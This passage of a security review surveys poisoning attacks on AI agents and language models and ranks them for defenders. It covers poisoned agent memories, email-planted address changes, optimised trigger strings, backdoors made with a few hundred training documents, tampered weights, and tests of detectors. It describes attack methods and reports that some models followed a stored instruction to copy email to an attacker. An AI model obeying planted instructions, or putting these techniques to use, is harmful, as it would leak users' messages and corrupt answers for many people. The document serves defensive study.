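The experiment also used only one pair of patients and one test question. Sunil and colleagues describe 50 wordings of the false explanation, but 50 attempts can't give a success rate of 6.67%, though one success in 15 would. They also mention queries that had accumulated in Llama's memory, so the memory may have held more than six ordinary records.

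Their attack was weaker than the original. It used two or four requests instead of 15, and both requests in their worked example still contained the false explanation. The original removed the explanation completely, which made its last records much harder to crowd out.

Dong and colleagues had already tested fuller memories. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for medications and from 98.9% to 97.8% for products. None of those ordinary requests mentioned the victim term. The researchers suggest that the drop was largest for patients because questions about different patients look alike. Attack success also fell when the memory already contained another attacker's poisoned records aimed at a different victim, from 50% to 30% in one test and from 86.7% to 70% in another.

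Together, the two studies suggest that the number of similar records protects a subject more than the size of the memory does. A patient whom staff ask about every day would be hard to attack, while a new patient, or a product that few people have searched for, would be more exposed. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very difficult to poison. That is plausible for common questions, but six records about one patient can't establish it.

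### A single message

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-message attack designed for a memory that is already in use. The first part of the message, the anchor, is a long list of words and subtopics from the target subject. For health, it lists dozens of symptoms so that many different health questions will retrieve the stored message. The second part is a short string, u, that makes the model produce a chosen output, t, once the stored message is in its prompt.

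The attacker finds u with a gradient search like the one Zou and colleagues used for suffixes. That search assumed that the string would come at the end of a request. A retrieved record can appear anywhere in a long prompt, next to text that the attacker can't predict. Tian and colleagues therefore minimised the average of

−log P(t | C(u))

over many invented prompts C(u), each with u inserted at a different place.

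The researchers first filled the memory with conversations on 19 subjects, then sent the poisoned message. The attack aimed to make the agent respond with an insult and a refusal to answer. In tests using the memory system MemoryOS and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the agent retrieved the poisoned record for 46.5% of later questions on the subject. The model produced the insult in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On another memory system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. The attack on MemoryOS never worked when a plain instruction or an ordinary suffix replaced the optimised string.

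This attack also became less effective as new conversations on the subject added ordinary records to the memory. The agent retrieved the poisoned record for the first question after an injection 61.4% of the time, but for only 35.4% of questions over the first 50.

Part of the threat remains, because this attack worked in a populated memory. Insulting the user in reply to any health question is also clearly a backdoor, with the subject as its trigger. But the gradient search requires the model's weights, so the attacker needs more than query access unless the product runs on an openly available model. A string made on Qwen2.5-7B still worked 75.6% of the time after that model was fine-tuned further, but it never worked on the 3B or 14B versions. Optimising the string on the 1.5B and 7B versions together raised the success rate from zero to 36.8% on the 3B version and 64.2% on the 14B version.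 A string made for Qwen and Mistral failed completely on Llama, although joining three separate strings, one for each model, worked on all three. These results do not show that the attack would succeed on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

The attack also relies on the memory keeping the original text, because an agent that rewrites or summarises what it stores could destroy the string. The attacker's message still has to reach the victim's memory, through a shared store or a compromised tool.

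### Storing an instruction and acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), like the study by Xu and colleagues, measures separately whether a model stores a malicious instruction and whether it acts on it, but it tests 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its attacker plants documents in a collection that the agent searches rather than sending queries, so the results concern what happens after poisoned text reaches an agent.

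Each run had four sessions, and the agent lost its conversation history between them. In the first, the user asked the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them. The collection it searched contained a fake memo telling staff to forward all outgoing email to an outside "audit monitor" address that belonged to the attacker. Two harmless sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review the stored policies and draft a status email.

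Seven models sent the email to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the address but sent nothing to it in 40 runs each. That looked like resistance until Leong supplied the content of the email and asked the agent to send it. The table gives the number of runs in which the attacker received a copy:

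| Model | User asked for a draft | User asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The first three models sent hardly any email when the user wanted only a draft, so those runs didn't test whether the models would obey the stored rule. An earlier version of the study had a similar problem because a programming error discarded the attacker's rule when the agent saved it, which made models look safer than they were. With the error reintroduced, GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in ten runs.

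The attack's success seems to depend heavily on how the stored record is worded. When the user asked GPT-5.6-sol or Haiku 4.5 to send the email, the attacker received a copy in 11 of the 17 runs where the memory held a plain instruction to forward mail, and in none of the 23 runs where it held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address. Several Claude models stopped the attack at the storage stage. Claude Opus 4.5 never saved the rule, and Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 stored the attacker's address only inside security warnings.

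The set-up favoured the attacker. The user told the agent to save whatever rules it found, and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious. The tools were also simulated, so Leong doesn't claim that these rates apply to real deployments. The results do show that some recent models will follow a stored instruction that the user never gave. They also show that injection success, which counts poisoned records, can overstate or understate the danger.

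### Attackers who send no queries

Separate memories don't protect a victim from an attacker who, like the outsider in Xu and colleagues' study, can get text to the victim's own agent. Such an attacker needs a channel to the victim but no account, and sees no outputs.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe an attack called GhostWriter in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In their example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. They tested 16 such scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, on five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each memory already held five days of simulated office work. The agents stored the planted information about 98% of the time, and it took effect about 60% of the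 time. Two systems that rewrite messages before saving them, Mem0 and ExpeL, stored and retrieved it somewhat less often.

The attacker can use public data to make the malicious email more likely to be retrieved. Torres and colleagues suggest sorting a public collection of office emails into topics, finding the topic closest to the request the attacker wants to exploit, and rewriting the malicious email until it is similar enough to that topic. This requires no access to the victim's agent or its embedding model.

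The success of these attacks depends heavily on the agent's design. Dash and colleagues tested 3,240 cases of poisoned web pages, emails, files and tool outputs on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw stored the poisoned content in 34.25% of cases, and a stored record influenced a later session 17.40% of the time. The rates for HERMES were 66.67% and 64.70%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

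HERMES saves to memory more readily than OpenClaw and loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned record doesn't have to compete with other records to be included. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. For some channels, including email and web pages, the researchers pasted the poison into the prompt and labeled it as external data, so the rates may differ when an agent fetches the content itself.

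There is little evidence about how often criminals use such attacks. Dash and colleagues point to incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and cite reports by security researchers, including a 2026 report from Microsoft's Defender team. These incidents are a reason to treat the weakness as a problem outside the laboratory too. But Dash and colleagues don't say how many victims there were or who carried out the attacks, so their list can't show that the technique is common.

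### Caches and document stores

A shared cache could also carry one user's influence to another. Suppose a service saves complete answers and reuses them when a later user asks a similar question. An attacker could word a question so that it produces a misleading answer but still counts as similar to what a victim is likely to ask. The service would then give the victim that answer until it expired. A cache that only saves intermediate calculations for identical text doesn't create this risk, because the model would have produced the same results anyway.

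Many systems also retrieve passages from a store of documents. If only the provider's staff can add documents, a customer's queries can't poison the store. But if the store takes in support tickets, reviews or corrections, a user can write to it through the product's normal controls. Sun and colleagues, for example, poisoned saved programming corrections.

A fake document can also defeat a defence that blocks an agent's access to its memory. Leong removed the tool that lets an agent recall what it has stored, which stopped the attack in eight of nine open models. But without the tool, some other models searched the document collection again, found the fake memo and followed it. Mistral Large 3 did so in 39 of 40 runs.

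### Defences and their errors

Giving each user a separate memory prevents an attacker from using queries to reach other users directly. However, it also prevents the system from using what it learned on one user's tasks to help another, and it doesn't protect against poisoned email. The remaining defences try to detect bad records, but most either miss many attacks or reject too many good records.

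One defense is to inspect requests before the agent stores them. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any request that might carry a risk. It caught 123 of 135 attack requests about patients, but also flagged 34 of 50 ordinary ones. On the shopping agent, it flagged no ordinary requests but caught only 53 of 135 attacks. When given a narrower instruction that described one patient's data being saved under another's, it caught 131 of the 135 patient attacks but none of those on the shopping agent.

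Dash and colleagues tried four detectors that other researchers had built for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The figures are percentages:

| Detector | Poisoned inputs caught | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 |
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 |

Even the best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84.44% of attacks that contained a recognisable command or pattern but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information. For instance, a web page might describe re-entering a password at a certain address as standard procedure. A detector that looks for commands would miss this because it contains none. Retraining PIGuard and CommandSans on poisoned memories raised their detection rates by about nine percentage points each.

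Another defence is to score each record for trust and save only those with high scores. Sunil and colleagues used the agent's own model to help set the scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, which kept out any poisoned ones but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151 records, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned. Apparently, a persuasive false explanation can raise a record's score as easily as it can fool the agent.

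Scores can also take account of where a record came from. In the middle setting of a defence by Torres and colleagues, a model rates each record from 0 to 1 on four points, and the software calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves a record if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a risk of 0.8, and the software rejects it. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so the same sender's claim that a colleague has a new address has a risk of 0.08. If the model rates that claim essential but untrustworthy, its usefulness is 0.6 and the software would save it, even though the researchers use this attack as their example. Their strictest setting also checks whether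 a record could redirect messages, which should help. They report that the whole defence makes the attack much less successful while making the agent only slightly less useful.

Filters can also screen records when the agent retrieves them. Tian and colleagues tried three detectors at this stage, which reduced their attack's success rate only from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. A fourth filter rejected text to which a small language model assigned a low probability, as it usually does to optimised strings. This filter stopped the attack completely but would also have blocked 71.8% of ordinary records.

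Larger models may be better judges. In Leong's tests, two small models never recognised the fake compliance memo. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and flagged none of the harmless documents. The result is promising but needs a harder test, because Leong used only one memo and ten harmless documents, and the judges weren't protecting a running agent.

A provider can also limit what the agent does with its memories. Leong added a standing instruction not to act on any email rules retrieved from memory, which worked in all 50 runs with GPT-5.1 and in none of the 50 with GPT-4.1-mini. Leong also tried a filter that removed forwarding instructions from the recalled text, along with any email address the user had not just mentioned. The filter cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on the three models for which Leong had reliable results, though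 an attacker could probably disguise the address. The confirmation step in Jiang and colleagues' system offers a firmer guarantee.

Poisoned records are easier to delete after an attack if the system notes where each record came from, as Dash and colleagues recommend. But deleting everything from the attacker's account may not be enough. EHRAgent stores every request with its own reasoning, so when a doctor asks about patient A and the agent looks up patient B, that mistake is saved as a new record under the doctor's name. The provider would have to find those records too, or later questions about patient A could retrieve them.

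## Which threats should defenders put first?

Defenders should start with the write path through which an attacker could do the most harm in their own system. That isn't always the path with the highest success rate in published experiments. For example, an attack that works one time in twenty is a serious threat if any customer can try it a thousand times a day. It should come before an attack that always works but is a small threat because only two trusted engineers could carry it out.

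### A method for ranking threats

The defender begins by listing everything the system reads when it answers, such as the weights, standing instructions, saved memories, documents and cached answers. The list should also include whatever shaped these things, such as the training data, the log of user ratings and the training code. The defender then asks four questions about each item:

1. Who can write to it? It might be a few engineers, every customer, or anyone who can send a user an email.
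2. Whose outputs does it affect? It might be one person's, one team's or every user's.
3. Would a change survive an update? Retraining may remove a backdoor from the weights, but not poison from saved memories or the rating log.
4. Can the operator undo it? This takes a clean earlier copy and a record of what has changed since.

Defenders can use a list of attacker capabilities to check that they haven't missed a threat. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list the capabilities of attackers of predictive models, such as classifiers, as query access and control of the training data, its labels, the model, the test inputs and the source code. For generative models, they list query access and control of the training data, the model and resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model reads while it answers.

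Query access can give an attacker some of the other capabilities if the system trains on users' ratings or saves their requests in a shared memory.

A rough formula combines the answers to the four questions:

H = n × u × d × h

Here n is the number of successful attacks expected in a year, u is the number of users each one affects, d is the number of days before someone removes it, and h is the harm to each affected user per day.

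Suppose a service has a million users, and its operator estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that someone tampers with the weights, affecting every user for 100 days. Leaving out h, the expected exposure is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 100,000 user-days per year. The operator also expects 20 successful attacks a year on memories each shared by a team of 50, with each attack lasting 30 days. That gives 20 × 50 × 30 = 30,000 user-days per year, so protecting the weights comes first.

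If all million users share one memory and 1% of them ask about the poisoned subject, the total for memory rises to 20 × 10,000 × 30 = 6,000,000, and memory comes first by a wide margin. The order changes again if the memory attack only produces bad shopping advice, the tampered model runs an attacker's commands, and the operator considers the commands 100 times as harmful.

These numbers are invented, and no operator can know n with much confidence. Defenders can still use the formula to find which guesses change the order of the threats. In this example, the number of people who share a memory matters more than the exact success rate of the attack.

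### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can add to the web text that developers use to pretrain language models. Researchers have usually measured poisoning by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. By that measure, large models look safer because they train on more data, so an attacker must plant more documents to reach the same share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the number of documents matters more than the share.

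Researchers trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

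Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

The attack worked with 250 documents on both the smallest and the largest model, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same share at every size, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model (250 × 260/12, since the two models trained on 12 and 260 billion tokens).

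The number of poisoned examples also mattered most for other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

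Getting 250 documents onto the web seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That 0.27% is roughly 1,700 times the share that worked on their largest model. Getting the documents through the developer's filters may be harder, especially if they contain long stretches of random text.

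If a filter removes a share c of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset must plant

250 / (1 − c)

If a filter's misses are random, removing 90% raises the number to 2,500, and removing 99% raises it to 25,000. But an attacker who finds a wording that always gets through still needs only 250.

The experiments don't show that 250 documents would put a harmful backdoor into a finished product. A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining the language-switching model on clean text, the attack's success rate slowly fell. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which made agents run an attacker's commands, did survive later training, but they used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times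 the 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

### Tampered weights

An attacker can also alter a finished model before the victim installs it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studied this threat for models whose weights anyone can download. The attacker has write access to the model file, for example as a dishonest maintainer, through a stolen publishing account, or by intercepting the download. They can't see the victim's queries or private data, or reach the machine that runs the model.

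Tanveer tried to make 18 models from 14 architecture families produce a chosen text when a trigger appeared. In the most successful case, the attack changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights in under six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at every position tested. Eight prompts are too few to show that the two models would perform equally well in use.

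In the main set of runs, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact text. Two more did so after larger changes to their weights, and another with different triggers. When the target was a longer text formatted as a request to run a tool, only 3 of 10 models produced it exactly. The change to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity on ordinary text from about 33 to nearly 10,900, which any customer would notice.

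Most of these results come from a single run, and a success means that the text appeared in one response. They show that the attack is possible on many kinds of model, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. Tanveer didn't establish whether the backdoors would survive fine-tuning. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits is a common way to make it smaller, and when this was simulated on three altered models that had produced the exact text, they stopped producing it. An attacker who expected the rounding might be able to design a backdoor that survives it.

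A buyer would have trouble checking such a model. Tanveer's scanner searches for unknown triggers and labels models "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labelled four of five backdoored files correctly and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious". It could therefore help an investigator who already suspected a model, but it couldn't clear one for use. Comparing the weights with those of a trusted original revealed the change to Phi-2, but also flagged a harmless fine-tuned model.

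Write access of this kind is hard to get, but an IBM team has obtained it in security tests. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes how the team used stolen credentials to replace companies' stored models with versions that carried ordinary malicious code but no trained trigger.

### How much access outsiders have

Experiments show what an attacker could do with a given kind of access, but not how many real systems allow that access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but not access the training data or weights. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access the training data. A typical backdoor attack needs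 access to both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, which 4.7% said outsiders had.

Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources, where an attacker could alter it before they collected it. Of all respondents, 48.1% said they fine-tuned models made by others, so a backdoor in one of those models could reach them without the attacker having any access to their systems.

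Grosse and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming that attackers have too much access. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers they considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, a range that was uncommon among the respondents' systems. The criticism is fair for small classifiers trained on a company's own records, but weaker for large language models, because Souly and colleagues needed to alter only a tiny fraction of that share.

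Most systems in the survey would also block Yu and colleagues' search for a universal perturbation, which needs well over 100,000 queries. Only about one respondent in six allowed more than 100,000 queries or set no limit, while 36.5% allowed none. An attacker would have to develop the perturbation on a similar open model instead and hope that it transferred.

These figures call for some caution because Grosse and colleagues collected them between April and July 2023, partly through personal contacts and online groups, and left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT. The researchers asked about access to data, weights, inputs and outputs, so their results don't show how many products now train on ratings or share memories between users.

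### The threats compared

The table applies the questions about access, persistence and reach to seven threats. The last column rates the evidence that each attack works, because there is little evidence on how often anyone attempts it.

| Threat | Access needed | Persistence | Reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered weights | Write access to the model file or its copy in memory | Until someone replaces the file; may survive fine-tuning | Everyone who uses that copy or a model derived from it | Strong for image classifiers and small language models; mixed across larger ones |
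| Poisoned training data | Ability to add or change training examples | For the life of the model; one backdoor survived three later stages of training | Everyone who uses the model or one derived from it | Strong for simple triggers in models of up to 13 billion weights; limited for harmful behaviour in finished assistants |
| User feedback | An account, and a provider that trains on ratings or corrections | Into the next version; small doses faded after clean training | Everyone who uses the next version | Moderate for false claims and insecure code in small models; weak for triggers planted through ratings alone |
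| Test-time adaptation | Ability to send inputs to a model that adapts to shared traffic | Lost accuracy can outlast the attack but fades; no trigger shown to last | Everyone served by the same adapting copy | Moderate for general damage to laboratory image classifiers; none for a lasting trigger |
| Shared memory | An account that writes to the same memory as the victim | Until someone deletes the record or others crowd it out; can survive a change of model | Users of that memory who ask about the poisoned subject | Strong for nearly empty memories; conflicting for full ones |
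| Per-user memory | A way to get text to the victim's agent, such as email | Until someone deletes the record; can survive a change of model | Usually one victim | Strong in laboratory agents, with large differences between designs |
| Universal perturbation | Queries, or a similar open model | Changes nothing in the system, but works until the model changes | Only inputs that carry the perturbation | Strong for image classifiers; mixed for chatbots |

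No single threat is worst by every measure. Tampering with weights and poisoning data affect the most people, but few outsiders have the access these attacks require. Universal perturbations need the least access, but they don't change other users' answers. Attacks through feedback and shared memory are difficult for defenders because an ordinary user can carry them out and affect many people. However, the evidence for these attacks is weaker or more conditional, and they are possible only in systems designed to keep what users send.

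### Start upstream, or with what any user can do?

Some defenders would protect the training data and weights first, even if attacks on them are rare, because one poisoned model can affect millions of people and other companies that build on it. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that weaknesses in foundation models, the large general models that many products rely on, can carry over into a wide range of applications. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning doesn't get harder as models grow. Once a backdoor is in the weights, the operator may have no way to find it and no clean version to restore.

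Other defenders would begin with attacks that any user could try. In black-box attacks, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, giving outsiders only queries and outputs was about five times as common as giving them access to training data. An attacker with an account can also fail many times with little risk, while one who steals an engineer's password might get caught.

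Reach alone doesn't justify putting upstream attacks first, because an attack that affects a million people matters little if its chance of success is one in a billion. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack on a finished assistant. Ease of access isn't enough to justify putting query attacks first either, because it doesn't make an attack persistent. Many of the systems that accept queries from outsiders may retain nothing from those queries that affects other users. An attacker with an account on such a system can't change the model, though they can still fool it.

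The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the system keeps what strangers send and uses it to answer other people. If it does, that path usually deserves attention first, because anyone with an account could affect as many users as an upstream attack would. Otherwise, the main persistent threats are upstream.

Other facts can change this order. A memory shared by five colleagues is a much smaller target than one shared by every customer. An operator who downloaded a model from an unknown publisher has more reason to worry about the weights than one who trained the model in-house. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer usually does less damage than an agent that can send money without asking for approval. Any write path is more dangerous when changes are slow to undo or can't be fully undone.

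Priorities also depend on what the defender controls. A company that trains foundation models can filter its pretraining data. Its customers can't, but they can choose their supplier, check the model file they receive and limit what the model can do.

Another reason not to follow the ranking mechanically is that some defenses take more money and time than others. Checking a publisher's digital signature takes little effort, so an operator should do it even if tampering is only the third most serious threat. Redesigning a shared memory might take months. Defenders should choose the order that reduces H most for the money and time available, which will often put a few easy precautions before the largest project.

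### A frozen model behind an API

When a company serves a frozen language model to customers and keeps each customer's conversations separate, the write paths are the model file, the standing instructions, the server software and the training data. Customers can't write to any of these unless the software has a flaw. The company should also check that it doesn't reuse one customer's saved answers for another.

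The company should first check where the weights came from and whether anyone has altered them. If it downloaded the model, it should verify a signature from a publisher it trusts. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, is weaker protection when it comes from the same page as the file, because an attacker who replaces one can replace the other. As Tanveer points out, even a valid signature shows only where a file came from, not how the model behaves. The company should also restrict who can replace the file on its servers and keep a read-only copy. It can then detect any later change by comparing the two files exactly, without needing a scanner that relies on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like.

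Restoring the read-only copy would undo tampering on the company's own servers. But a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data would be in that copy too, and removing it might require changing suppliers.

Universal perturbations come next for most such companies. They are probably a more frequent problem than tampering, but each affects only the inputs that carry it, and query limits slow the search for one. They should come first if the model decides which images or comments a website may publish, because the harm then comes from the attacker's own input, and a single perturbation could get thousands of forbidden posts through.

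User feedback, adaptation and shared memory don't belong on this company's list. If the company later adds a rating button and starts training on the ratings, it should redo the list.

### An assistant retrained on user ratings

If a company retrains its assistant on user ratings every month, the rating log becomes the most exposed write path. Anyone with an account can add to it, and the model trained on it serves every user. The evidence that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger through ratings alone is weak, but Hillel and colleagues' experiments with false claims and insecure code are reason enough to put this path first.

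Suppose the company tolerates suspicious ratings up to 0.1% of the training set. That allows 100 poisoned examples among 100,000 ratings, but 10,000 among 10 million. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues' findings suggest, this rule gets weaker as the product grows, and a fixed limit per account and per topic would be safer. However, Souly and colleagues tested pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not training on ratings, and Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more. A fixed limit is the more cautious choice until this question is settled.

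The company can also reduce the harm from an attack that gets through. If it first releases each version to 1% of a million users for a week, a fault found in that week causes at most 10,000 × 7 = 70,000 user-days of exposure, compared with 7 million for a full release. This works well for a false claim on a popular subject, but much less well for a rare trigger, which might not appear once during the trial.

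To undo an attack, the company needs the previous version of the model and a record of which ratings were used to train each version. Without that record, it may have to discard a month of feedback before retraining.

The original model comes second on this company's list. Tampering with it would have just as wide a reach, but far fewer people can do it. Monthly retraining might weaken an existing backdoor, although the results of Hu and colleagues are a reason not to rely on this.

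### An agent with shared memory

The third company runs an agent that answers staff questions, reads email and can send messages or change records. All staff share its memory and can write to it, and outsiders may be able to do so through email. A poisoned record would remain after the model was replaced, and the agent can act on it. Shared memory is therefore the first priority, and memories planted by email are a close second.

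The company should first decide who needs to share memory. If the agent serves several departments, giving each its own memory reduces both u and the number of people who could attack any one department. An agency that runs the same agent for competing clients has a stronger reason to separate them, because one client's staff might want to harm another client.

It should then require a person's confirmation before the agent does anything costly or hard to reverse. A confirmation step outside the model can stop a harmful action whether the agent's request results from tampered memory, a tampered model, a poisoned training set or a malicious email. Vassilev and colleagues similarly report advice to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that attacker-controlled outputs do less damage. Tanveer notes that text in the format of a tool request does nothing until other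 software accepts and runs it. Confirmation protects only the actions it covers, so a false answer about a customer's account would still reach the employee who asked.

An attack on an agent's memory is harder to undo than an attack on a model's weights, because records the agent wrote while following the poisoned ones can contain the same poison. Daily copies of the memory would help. If the first poisoned record is ten days old, restoring the copy from the day before it was written removes that record and everything derived from it. The company would also lose ten days of useful records, though it could check some of them and put them back.

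The order would be different for a small firm where five trusted colleagues share the agent's memory, the agent can't read outside messages, and nobody has checked the model's publisher. An outsider would have no obvious way to alter the memory, but may already have altered the weights. The firm should replace the model with one from a source it can verify before it spends money on memory filters.
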